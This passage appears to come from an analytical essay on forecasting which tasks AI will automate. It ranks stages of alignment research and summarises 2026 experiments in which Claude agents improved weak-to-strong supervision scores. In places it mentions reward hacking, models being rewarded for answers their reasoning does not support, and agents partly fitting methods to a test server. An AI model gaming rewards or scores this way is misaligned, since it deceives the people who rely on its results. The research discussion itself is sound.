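Frey and Osborne had thought that a joke-writing program would need stated criteria for what is funny. Developers found a way round this by asking people to compare answers. A person reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. From many such choices, the developers train a second model, called a reward model, to give each answer a score r that predicts what people will choose:

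P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

This is the same curve that Frey and Osborne used to turn their classifier's output into a probability. If A scores one point more than B, people should prefer A about 73% of the time, and if A scores two points more, they should prefer it about 88% of the time. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This method lets people train a model on which jokes they find funnier without having to explain why.

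The method teaches the model to produce what its raters like, which is not always good. A rater who doesn't know the subject may prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) warns that training on a reward model's scores alone can lead to reward hacking, in which the language model learns to raise its score without doing the task better. But raters' preferences were evidently a good enough guide for ordinary essays and translations.

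### One score for many tasks

Frey and Osborne labelled whole occupations, so a job with nine easy tasks and one hard one got the same label as a job with ten hard ones. Eloundou and colleagues, who built their ratings up from tasks, suggest that scoring whole occupations may be one reason the 2013 scores are so weakly related to their own.

Averaging task scores within occupations also hides differences. Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018), in *What Can Machines Learn and What Does It Mean for Occupations*, had people rate on a five-point scale how suitable each of more than 2,000 work activities was for machine learning. The standard deviation was 0.31 across tasks but 0.11 across occupations, so averaging removed almost two-thirds of the spread.

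Even a single task can be too coarse to rate. One official task for tax preparers is to prepare tax returns for individuals or small businesses. Dominski, Boes and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, point out that this involves gathering the client's documents, computing the taxable income, talking to the client and authorising the return. They split 19,281 official tasks into 99,157 smaller ones before rating any of them.

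### Training on answers that a program can check

Models trained to imitate finished work also pick up its mistakes, and imitation makes it hard for them to become much better than the people they copy. The next advance was to let models practise through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a method that *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* traces to two projects from 2024, DeepSeekMath and Tulu 3. The model attempts a problem several times, and a program marks each attempt by comparing the final answer with a key or running the code against tests. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely.

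Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are right. Right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. One common version of the method measures each attempt against its group:

- A right attempt gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.7, so training makes it more likely.
- A wrong attempt gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about −0.6, so training makes it less likely.

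If all eight attempts fail, none is better than the average, so the model learns nothing. It therefore has to succeed occasionally before practice can help, and it usually learns to do that by imitating finished work. According to *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), many developers adopted this kind of training for mathematics and code after it worked for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reasons at length before it answers.

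Practice of this kind needs an enormous amount of marking. In next-word training, the text supplies a right answer for every token, whereas in reinforcement learning the model may get one verdict for a whole chain of reasoning. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* reports that the first version of DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens on each problem from a mathematics competition, and a version released in May 2025 used about 23,000. People could not read and mark millions of such attempts, but a program can. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions and games as areas where automatic checking works, but does not list legal strategy or deciding which experiment to run.

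Automatic checks also make mistakes. A checker can reject a correct answer because of its format, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, and incorrect code can pass weak tests. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) describes models earning a reward for a correct final answer that their reasoning doesn't support. Models still improved quickly at mathematics and code, so a check evidently doesn't have to be perfect to be useful.

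### Wei's claim about checking

In 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, turned this experience into a general prediction. He claimed that the ease of training AI to do a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He listed five properties that make a task verifiable:

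- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Many solutions can be checked at once.
- The result of the check closely tracks the real quality.
- Solutions can be ranked, and not only passed or failed.

Wei notes that preparation can make a task easier to check. Reading code for errors is tedious, but someone who has written good tests can check any number of programs quickly. Other tasks stay hard to check however much anyone prepares. For example, anyone can quickly propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people takes years. Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, made a similar argument later in 2025. He called verifiability the most predictive feature of a task now that developers set an objective and let training find the program instead of writing it by hand.

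Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, and that most of those benchmarks are easy to check. But he also says that hard-to-check benchmarks would be unlikely to become popular. His sample therefore contains few hard-to-check tasks, which makes it a poor test of whether such tasks take longer to automate. Narayanan found the same kind of selection behind Moravec's paradox.

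Fluent prose is a counterexample to the rule that AI masters easily checked tasks first. GPT-4 probably wrote good school essays in 2023, about three years before AI could prove publishable theorems, even though essays are harder to check than mathematics. Readers disagree about which of two essays is better, and Wei himself says that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. In an experiment by Noy and Zhang, which Schaal (2025) summarises in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, people did writing tasks from their own line of work. Access to ChatGPT cut the time they took by 0.8 standard deviations and raised the quality of the text by 0.4.

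Wei could correctly reply that next-word training does have an exact check, since the text supplies the right answer for every token. But then any task with plenty of examples would count as verifiable, which would make the claim hard to refute. The reply also confuses predicting the next word of somebody else's essay, which a program can check exactly, with writing a good essay, which it can't. A ranking rule will be clearer if it treats the number of examples and checkability as separate factors.

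*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) tests this more directly by training a model in several ways and measuring the effect on tasks with and without exact answers. Every method raised the score on a standard coding test, from 58.5 to between 78.0 and 84.2. Training on mathematics problems with checked answers added 24.4 points, although the problems included almost no programming, and training on chat scored by a reward model added 23.8. The quality of open-ended answers, by contrast, depended on the training method. Wei seems right that checkable tasks are easier to improve, but coding improved even without a program checking code during training.

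Easy checking isn't enough either. Anyone can see whether a shirt is neatly folded, but folding it takes a capable robot. Angry Birds has an exact score, but no leading laboratory seems to have tried hard to master the game.

### Two earlier measures that did better

Some forecasters had moved beyond stated rules before language models could write a decent paragraph. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell (2017), in *What can machine learning do?*, gave eight criteria for tasks that suit machine learning:

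1. The task turns well-defined inputs into well-defined outputs.
2. Large sets of digital examples exist, or someone can create them.
3. The task gives clear feedback, with clear goals and measures.
4. It needs no long chains of reasoning that depend on background knowledge or common sense.
5. Nobody needs a detailed explanation of the result.
6. Some errors are acceptable.
7. The task doesn't change quickly over time.
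8. It needs no dexterity or mobility.

The second and third criteria come close to describing the mechanisms that later produced language models and trained them to reason. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell also saw that creative work, such as designing heat exchangers, could be automated if people could specify what they wanted and a machine could test many alternatives. They expected parts of sales work to suit machine learning because transcripts of online chats record which answers lead to a sale.

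The fourth criterion was Brynjolfsson and Mitchell's clearest mistake. It would have counted against mathematical research, one of AI's biggest successes of 2026. They made an exception for chess and Go, where a computer can simulate millions of games and label each one with its winner. Proof checkers and answer keys later provided similar labels for mathematics, so the exception covered much more than it first seemed to. However, they limited their criteria to the dominant method of the time, which learned from labelled examples.

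The scores look worse than the criteria they were based on. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied an extended version of the criteria to the whole US economy, using ratings from an online crowd, concierges and mechanical drafters scored highest, at 3.9 out of 5, and funeral directors followed at 3.89. Animal scientists had the second-lowest score, 3.09, but Eloundou and colleagues' human raters later put them among the five occupations most exposed to language models. Half of all occupations scored between 3.40 and 3.50, so small disagreements between raters could easily have changed the order.

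Webb (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market*, scored jobs by how much the wording of their task descriptions overlaps with the wording of patents for a technology, rather than by asking people for their opinions. If many AI patents mention diagnosing diseases, for instance, a job that involves diagnosing diseases gets a higher score for AI. He found that low-wage jobs were most exposed to robots, middle-wage jobs to ordinary software, and high-wage "non-routine" jobs to AI. The last finding conflicts with the economists' 2003 table.

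Webb's measure got the general direction right but gave a weak signal. Eloundou and colleagues found that, with other measures held constant, moving from the bottom to the top of his 100-point AI scale was associated with only about seven percentage points more exposure in their human ratings. High pay is also too broad a category, since it covers both surgeons and software developers. Patents describe only what someone has already invented and chosen to patent, so in 2019 they could contain little about programs that write code from a request in plain English.

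Later ratings provide some support for both Webb's AI scores and the crowd's ratings, although these later ratings are other people's estimates, not outcomes. Eloundou and colleagues found that both were positively related to exposure. Schaal, holding Eloundou and colleagues' own ratings constant, also found a positive relationship for Webb's scores, but found negative ones for the crowd's ratings and for Frey and Osborne's scores.

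### A rule with five features

These successes and failures suggest five features to score. The rule below is an illustration and not a published measure. Each feature gets 0, 1 or 2 points, and a higher total predicts earlier automation.

| Feature | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital examples of finished work | Hardly any | A moderate number, or records of only part of the work | A very large collection |
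| Checkability | Experts need weeks, or can't agree | A competent person can usually judge the result within a day | A program can check it in seconds |
| Tolerance of errors | One mistake can kill someone | Mistakes are costly but repairable | A bad attempt can go in the bin |
| No physical action | Skilled handling of objects or bodies | Simple controls, such as a steering wheel | Everything happens on a computer |
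| Developers' incentive | No leading developer has much reason to try | A useful product or a research prize | A very large market, or work the developers do themselves |

Four of the features appear in some form in Brynjolfsson and Mitchell's list. The incentive is new, and Angry Birds is the reason for including it.

To limit hindsight, the scores should describe each task as it stood in mid-2020, before GPT-3. Three tasks show how this works:

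- **Simple Python code:** There was a huge amount of public code (2), a program can run tests on the result (2), a failed attempt costs almost nothing (2), everything happens on a computer (2), and developers write code themselves (2). The total is 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 10.
- **Publishable theorems:** Mathematicians had published many proofs, but far less text than programmers or essayists, and they often skip steps (1). Proof-checking software existed, but someone first had to translate the proof into a formal language (1). A failed proof can go in the bin (2), the work happens on a computer (2), and success promised prestige more than revenue (1). The total is 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 7.
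- **Driving for a living:** Companies had recorded a great deal of driving but few examples of the rarest dangers (1). An examiner can judge a drive within an hour (1). A mistake can kill someone (0), the controls are simple (1), and the market is very large (2). The total is 1 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 2 = 5.

The full backtest uses the eight tasks and the actual order from the earlier outcome table:

| Task | Examples | Checking | Errors | No physical action | Incentive | Total | Rule's place | Actual place |
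|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Python code | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Amateur translation | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| School history essay | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Publishable theorems | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 4.5 | 5 |
| AI research | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 4.5 | 6 |
| Driving for a living | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Folding laundry | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 7.5 |
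| Surgery | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 7.5 |

The rule's rank correlation with the actual order is 0.89, compared with 0.44 for the popular version of Moravec's paradox, the best of the three older rankings. The largest error is driving, which the rule puts after theorems and AI research. Waymo automated driving sooner than that partly by limiting its cars to certain areas, which the rule doesn't account for. If driving is dated from the 2020 Phoenix service, the correlation falls to 0.60, and if it counts as unfinished, the correlation rises to 0.94.

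### How much the backtest is worth

The rule should fit the eight outcomes well because it was built to explain them after they were known. Its correlation of 0.89 would be impressive if someone had written the rule down in 2020. Hindsight affects the choice of features more than the individual scores. For example, someone working from Brynjolfsson and Mitchell's list in 2017 would have had no reason to drop the criterion about long chains of reasoning, which counts against mathematics.

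A much simpler rule, which scores only whether a task needs physical action, gives a correlation of 0.71, so most of the five-feature rule's apparent success comes from putting desk work before manual work. That distinction will be of little use for alignment research, nearly all of which happens at a computer. Among the five desk tasks alone, the five-feature rule has a correlation of 0.87. A random order would match that about one time in twenty, and the result is weaker evidence than those odds suggest because the features were chosen with the outcomes already known.

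Forecasters can guard against hindsight by fixing the definitions now and applying them to tasks they didn't use to choose those definitions. The raters shouldn't know the outcomes, which rules out using a current language model to score tasks as they stood in 2020, because its training data covers what happened since. Future tasks don't have this problem if the raters publish their scores before anyone has results.

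The eight cases also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because the same technology, language models, accounts for all five desk tasks. Those five are closer to one success than to five independent ones. A larger backtest could use the 2016 survey's 27 other tasks, which Levermore has already judged. The larger sample should include tasks that are hard for both people and machines, as Narayanan's criticism of selection implies. For example, the rule would give predicting stock prices at least 8 points, more than proving theorems, because there are decades of digital prices, the market reveals the right answer, and the task requires no physical work. Yet AI has made little progress on it. Wei's claim covers only tasks that are possible to solve, and the rule needs a similar condition, such as that some people can already do the task reliably.

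The equal weights have no theoretical basis. Schaal's index, which also averages four features scored from 0 to 2, has the same weakness, and he acknowledges that another weighting was possible. For the eight tasks, doubling the weight of any one feature gives a correlation between 0.81 and 0.89, and dropping any one gives between 0.78 and 0.88. The features overlap, so changing the weights often leaves the order much the same.

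Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, found a similar overlap on a much larger scale. They had a language model score 17,951 tasks for how well AI could learn them through reinforcement learning, using eight features that include checkability and how easily a computer can simulate the task. A single underlying factor explained 69% of the variation in the eight scores. Unlike the rule above, their method gives a task that needs a body zero whatever its other scores, because good training examples can't substitute for a body. Doing the same here would raise the correlation only from 0.89 to 0.90. But if a zero for incentives also made the total zero, a task like Angry Birds would lose its eight points from the other features, because a task isn't automated if nobody tries.

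Anyone using such a rule should therefore try several weightings and trust only the parts of the order that stay the same under all of them. Several raters should also score each task. Tomei and Klein Teeselink's three AI raters agreed closely, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 across tasks, but their paper cites a study in which three models applying Eloundou and colleagues' definitions gave the same label to only 57 to 73% of tasks. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) cites a systematic review that found that different ways of measuring exposure often contradict one another.

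The most serious threat is a new method of building AI, because it could make the present features irrelevant without any warning in the old data. *Technology and Labor Markets* (Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) compares patents with the tasks of US occupations over almost two centuries. Occupations whose cognitive tasks were more exposed to new technology tended to gain jobs before the computer era but to lose them after the 1960s. A rule fitted to the earlier decades would therefore have predicted the wrong direction for the later ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warned in 2018 that their criteria would need updating as machine learning changed, and within a few years the criteria did need updating.

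No backtest can rule this out, but a forecaster can say in advance what would show that a feature has stopped working. The availability of digital examples matters because models learn by imitation, so it should lose weight if AI starts to master tasks with hardly any recorded examples, as programs did in Go by playing against themselves. Physical action should lose weight if robots begin to learn new manual jobs in weeks. Checkability is already changing. Tomei and Klein Teeselink's scores allow for training in which one AI system grades another's work against a written list of criteria, so a task that only an expert could judge in 2020 may score higher now. The higher score is justified only if the AI grader agrees with the experts often enough, which someone has to measure separately for each kind of work.

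## Dividing alignment research into tasks and ranking them

The five-feature rule scores tasks, but most published forecasts about alignment research rank whole fields. Every field mixes coding, measurement and judgement, so a single score for a field hides differences between its tasks, much as Frey and Osborne's scores for occupations did.

### Ranking by field

In June 2026, someone moving into technical AI safety ranked ten of its fields in a forum post titled *Which technical AI safety fields are going to be automated first?* The author scored each field out of five on feedback quality, which is how easily people can verify the field's results, and on economic incentive, which is how much the leading laboratories stand to gain from automating it. The author assumed AI with superhuman coding and reasoning, and ranked the fields by when such AI would run the whole research process with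 few or no people involved. The table runs from earliest to latest.

| Field | What it involves | Feedback | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalable oversight | Supervising systems more capable than their supervisors | 3 | 5 |
| Interpretability | Studying a model's internal workings | 5 | 4 |
| AI control | Keeping a model from doing harm even if it is deceptive | 3 | 4 |
| Model organisms | Training models to misbehave on purpose, in order to study them | 4 | 2 |
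| Emergent misalignment | Finding out how training makes a model misbehave when nobody intended it | 3 | 3 |
| Evaluations | Testing what models can do and what they tend to do | 2 | 4 |
| Technical governance | Building tools for regulation, such as ways to track computing hardware | 3 | 2 |
| Field building | Starting and running new research organisations | 1 | 2 |
| Theoretical alignment | Working out in theory which human values a system should follow | 1 | 2 |
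| Agent foundations | Developing the theory of idealised agents | 1 | 1 |

The order mostly follows the sum of the two scores, except that scalable oversight, with 8 points, ranks above interpretability, with 9. The author put scalable oversight first because automating the other fields depends on it, but admitted that this argument may be circular, since automating oversight research also requires good oversight. Interpretability was first in an earlier version. The author called the reasoning "rough and hand-wavy" and thought evaluations and emergent misalignment could reasonably go elsewhere in the list, depending on how much one trusts AI-written tests.

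A January 2026 forecast, *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, ranks some of the same fields very differently, placing scalable oversight fourth out of five. Its author rated each field from 1 to 10 on seven factors, averaged those ratings with ones from three AI systems, and weighted the factors by importance. Evaluations of dangerous capabilities scored highest (5.93), followed by AI control (5.78), interpretability (5.53), scalable oversight (4.76) and alignment theory (4.04). Almost three-quarters of alignment theory's score comes from one factor, how little computing power theorists need. Needing little computing power means that extra labour would help the field, but it doesn't show whether AI could supply that labour.

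Hobbhahn (2025), in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, also expected scalable oversight to be among the harder fields, because most of its progress still depended on new concepts. Three people who know the subject have therefore ranked scalable oversight first of ten, fourth of five, and among the hardest. The January and June rankings differ partly because the January forecast is about a tenfold speed-up and the June one is about full automation. But their ratings of feedback quality in interpretability also differ, at 3.88 out of 10 in January and 5 out of 5 in June.

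They were probably thinking of different tasks. The June author had in mind work such as steering, where a researcher changes a model's internal activity and checks whether its output changes as expected. That is easy to check, but the same author doubted that AI would invent new interpretability methods without some human insight. Hobbhahn describes interpretability tasks of increasing difficulty. An easy one is to try several different mathematical functions inside an existing tool. A harder one is to improve one step of the tool and compare the results rigorously. Inventing an entirely new approach is harder still, and Hobbhahn expected that to be more difficult to automate than the typical project to make AI more capable.

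One commenter on the June ranking expected all the fields to be automated at once. The author replied that models would learn some research skills, such as implementation and review, before others, and that the fields relying most on those skills would be automated first. If so, ranking fields requires both ranking tasks and guessing how much of each task a field contains, and scoring the tasks directly avoids that guess.

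### Dividing the work by stage

The alternative is to follow a project from the first idea to the final decision. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) does this for AI research in general. It lists more than sixty tasks and rates how far current AI automates each one, from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does it end to end with little or no human involvement). Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) gives the six task categories as decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. O\*NET itself, the official American database, is far too coarse for this purpose. For example, its first task for computer scientists, to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", covers almost everything they do.

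Epoch AI's researchers split a task whenever AI seemed likely to automate its parts at very different times. They considered grouping tasks by phase of model training instead, but "writing code for experiments" would have appeared in several phases. Grouping by research field creates the same overlap, because programmers in interpretability and AI control do much the same work. Anthropic now divides its work by task too. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that the company drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, sorted them into 542 groups at different levels of detail, and had Claude rate them on Epoch AI's scale.

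Dividing research into stages also helps distinguish how long a task takes from how important it is. Owen interviewed eight AI researchers for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), and their descriptions suggested that forming hypotheses and planning take little of a project's time, while coding and debugging take a lot. A field could therefore automate the tasks that take most of its researchers' time and still have to wait for a person to decide what to try next.

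Dividing research by stage also has drawbacks. A stage that matters a great deal in one field can barely exist in another. Agent foundations, for example, involves hardly any experiment code. Epoch AI also acknowledges that a list based on how people work may miss the ways AI systems would do research, such as not needing to write each other memos. Someone choosing a specialism still has to think about fields, but can do so by asking which stages fill the working week in each one.

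### Nine stages

Nine stages are enough to separate the main kinds of work. Each has one example.

1. Literature search: finding every published attempt to measure flattery in language models before starting another one.
2. Experiment code: writing a program that trains a sparse autoencoder, a tool for breaking a model's internal activity into separate features, on one chosen layer with given settings.
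3. Running and debugging training: finding out why a training run that reports no errors produces numbers that are mathematically wrong, which one of Owen's interviewees called "very hard to debug".
4. Searching for a method that raises a given score: trying different prompts and training data for a monitor, a model that watches another model for misbehaviour, until it catches more.
5. Generating test cases: building a simulated workplace that gives a model the chance to misbehave, and in which a program can check afterwards whether it did.
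6. Reading ambiguous results: deciding what a feature found by the sparse autoencoder represents.
7. Designing the measure: defining deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well to hide other aims, precisely enough that a test for it tests the right thing.
8. Choosing the question: deciding whether a team should spend the next year on monitors or on interpretability.
9. Judging whether a system is safe enough: combining all the evidence into a probability that a new model is not secretly pursuing aims of its own, before anyone deploys it.

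*What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026), the source of several of these examples, sorts research tasks into four classes. Africa expects AI to automate well-specified technical work first, then open-ended technical work, then the work of turning vague concerns into precise questions, and finally strategic judgement.

### Scoring the stages

Only three of the five features affect the order, because every stage gets the same score on the other two. All nine stages happen on a computer, so each gets 2 points for physical action. AI developers do all nine themselves, so each also gets 2 points for incentive.

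Experiment code and literature search score 2 for examples, since public code and papers with reference lists are plentiful. Most of the other stages score 1 because the public record covers only part of the work. Papers rarely include the questions their authors rejected or the runs that failed. Assessing whether a system is safe scores 0, because full assessments are rare and nobody has yet had the chance to make one for a system far more capable than people.

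The two stages whose output a program can check, by running tests on code or calculating a score, get 2 for checkability. The stages that produce a list of papers, a test case or a repaired training run get 1, because a competent person can usually judge these within a day, though a missing paper is easy to overlook. The remaining stages get 0. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call a task fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success, and warn that people's judgement is systematically wrong on some fuzzy tasks. They class measuring the right thing, steering research and combining evidence as fuzzy.

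*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, by a member of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, describes a further problem with judging safety. The most direct way to test a drug is to give it to patients. Testing it in a dish is safest but may reveal little about how it affects patients. Deploying a superintelligence is likewise the most direct way to test it, but if the safety assessment was wrong, there may be no second attempt.

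The indirect evidence is also hard to combine. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all indicate a model is safe but share an assumption. Suppose that if the assumption holds, each paper has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous model, independently of the others. All ten would then miss it about six times in a million. But if there is a 5% chance that the assumption is false, and all ten papers fail when it is, the chance of missing the danger rises to about 5%. Each paper could be sound given the assumption, and someone who treated them as independent would still underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 8,000.

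Tasks score 2 for tolerance of errors if researchers can discard the mistakes, as they can with a useless search result, a failed method, a broken test case or faulty experiment code. Tasks score 1 if mistakes waste resources. A bad training run wastes computing power, and a wrong interpretation, measure or research question can waste months of other people's work. Judging safety scores 0 because a wrong verdict could be catastrophic.

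| Stage | Examples | Checking | Errors | No physical action | Incentive | Total | Predicted place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment code | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| Literature search | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 2.5 |
| Searching for a method that raises a given score | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 2.5 |
| Generating test cases | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Running and debugging training | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 5 |
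| Reading ambiguous results | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Designing the measure | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Choosing the question | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Judging whether a system is safe enough | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 9 |

The ranking doesn't depend much on the weights. Doubling the weight of any one feature, or dropping the feature, can reverse the order of only one pair of stages, literature search and the search for a better method, though dropping a feature also creates some ties. Running and debugging training ranks above the three stages that scored 6 points only because it is easier to check. If experts take weeks to find silent errors in training, the four stages tie.

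The rule can't separate the three tied stages, but Africa's classes would. Africa counts interpreting a feature as open-ended technical work, defining deceptive alignment as making a vague concern precise, and setting research agendas as strategic judgement, which gives the order in the table. Africa's classes don't support this order independently, because they rest partly on the same properties as the rule, including easy verification and plentiful training data. Giving the last three stages a lower incentive score, similar to the June ranking, would also put reading results first among the tied stages.

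The tasks ranked as the first to be automated may be harder to automate than the ranking suggests. Bowkis and colleagues point out that automated red teaming, in which AI looks for ways to make a model misbehave, appears to be a clear task but involves many judgement calls. These include which behaviours to look for, how to build the environment and how to interpret what the model did. An agent could produce thousands of test cases that run without errors but test the wrong thing.

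The definitions were fixed before anyone applied the rule to alignment research, but agents had already done some of this research by December 2026, so these scores aren't a forecast either. The stages whose outcomes are less well known provide a better test.

### What the older rules would have predicted

By the economists' rule, two of the stages would be automated early, because a programmer could write at least a crude version that does much of the job. A search engine can match keywords and follow citations, and a short script can try every setting on a list and keep the best. The other seven stages are nonroutine. Writing experiment code is one of them, because nobody can state the rules for turning an idea into a program. Running a training job is partly routine, since watching a graph for a sudden jump is much like monitoring the temperature of a steel line, but finding the fault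 is not routine.

The popular version of Moravec's paradox would place literature search and writing realistic test cases after the other seven stages, because those two are largely language work and the others are mostly reasoning. It would give writing code and judging whether a system is safe the same rank. Moravec's own ranking, which puts general reasoning last, would be much closer to the five-feature order.

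In the comparison, a stage is "early" under the five-feature rule if it scores at least 8 points and "late" if it scores 6 or fewer. Under the other two rules, "early" and "late" describe a stage's position relative to the others among these nine.

| Stage | Five-feature rule | Routine rule | Popular Moravec rule | Which rule stands alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment code | Early | Late | Early | Routine |
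| Literature search | Early | Early | Late | Moravec |
| Searching for a method that raises a given score | Early | Early | Early | None |
| Generating test cases | Early | Late | Late | Five-feature |
| Running and debugging training | Middle | Late | Early | All three differ |
| Reading ambiguous results | Late | Late | Early | Moravec |
| Designing the measure | Late | Late | Early | Moravec |
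| Choosing the question | Late | Late | Early | Moravec |
| Judging whether a system is safe enough | Late | Late | Early | Moravec |

The rank correlation between the five-feature order and the routine rule's is 0.53, and with the popular Moravec rule's it is −0.37.

Searching for a method that raises a given score is the easiest stage to test, because the score comes with the task. It is also the least informative, because all three rules predict that AI will do it early, so success by agents would not favour any of them. Test cases are more informative, because only the five-feature rule places them early. Debugging would be more informative still, because each rule makes a different prediction, but the predictions are so close together that a test would need to date the outcome fairly precisely.

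The four late stages can count against the popular Moravec rule, but they can't help us choose between the five-feature rule and the economists' rule, which make the same prediction for different reasons. The economists' reason is that nobody can write down how to choose a good research question, while the five-feature rule's is that nobody can quickly tell whether a choice was good. The predictions would differ if someone found a fast, reliable check but the rules for choosing remained impossible to state. The economists' rule would still put the conceptual stages late, but the five-feature rule would move them earlier. Africa expects that new ways to test claims about alignment would do more than anything else to speed up the automation of those stages.

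## Checking the ranking: alignment work with a numerical score

In 2026, AI agents did enough alignment research to test part of the nine-stage ranking. In the two main experiments, both from Anthropic, people chose the problem and the score, while the agents proposed training methods, wrote and ran the code, read the results and decided what to try next. The experiments therefore provide evidence about several stages, not only the search for a method that raises a given score.

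### A weak teacher and a strong student

Weak-to-strong supervision means training a more capable model on the judgements of a less capable one. People may one day have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do, and researchers can test a version of that problem today by using a small model to supervise a larger one.

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher was a model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student had 4 billion. The teacher read pairs of chat replies and marked the one it predicted people would prefer, making many mistakes. The student then trained on those marks without seeing the correct ones. A student that copies its teacher faithfully also copies the mistakes, but it may already be able to recognise some of them, and a good training method would make it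 use that ability.

The score is called performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy the same student reaches when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 64.6% has recovered 4.6 of the 20 points between the teacher and the ceiling, so its PGR is 0.23. One that reaches 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97.

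The accuracies in that example are invented, but the two PGRs are the experiment's main results. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents worked for five more days, a total of 800 agent-hours, and reached 0.97. Their work cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 per agent-hour.

Each agent had its own workspace, a forum for sharing findings, and access to a server that returned a PGR for any set of predictions. Nobody prescribed a workflow. In earlier trials, a fixed sequence of steps had made the agents rush untested ideas into full training runs, whereas agents without one tended to run a small test first. Each agent did start with a different, deliberately vague direction. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached only about three times the human score, according to Anthropic's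 *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

Several of the agents' methods were simple. One trained the student on the half of the labels the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them, and scored 0.68. Another, which scored 0.78, estimated how likely each label was to be right by comparing the teacher's confidence with the student's preference under several wordings of the question. It then trained the student on the corrected labels and repeated the process.

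### How far the methods carried

The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, so they were partly selecting methods that happened to suit the test data. Wen and colleagues therefore tested two of the methods on new tasks, judging whether mathematical answers and computer programs were correct. They allowed themselves to adjust settings but not the methods themselves. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on code, probably because it relied on the student's untrained guesses, which were much weaker there.

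They also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using Anthropic's training system. It improved the result by 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from noise. The method works only if the student has fairly clear preferences before training, and on the commercial data those preferences were too weak to correct many labels.

Accounts differ on which method was tested on Sonnet 4. Anthropic describes it as the agents' "most effective", but Wen and colleagues identify it as the one with a PGR of 0.78, so the method that scored 0.97 was apparently not tried on that model. The Decoder added in the headline of *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* that the results "vanished in production", which is too strong a conclusion from a trial of one method with one simple way of reading the model's preferences. Still, the trial gives no reason to think that a high PGR on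 small models predicts a gain on a large one.

### Ten alignment failures

The August study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, used a broader set of problems. It covered ten kinds of bad behaviour, each shown by a small public model. Four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others, running Claude Opus 4.8, then spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to train the behaviour out. Each attempt had one graphics processor for about 30 minutes. The agents could not use answers from a stronger model as training data, and another copy of Claude checked their code before it ran.

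The agents worked to raise a score built from three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated the share of the gap that the training closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The score combines the shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers together and takes the nth root. If a method closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 63% but the geometric mean is 43%. If it closes nothing on one of them, the score is zero, so an agent can't score well by closing the gap on one benchmark and ignoring the others.

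| Failure | What the model does wrong | Share of gap closed | Size of the larger test model |
|---|---|---|---|
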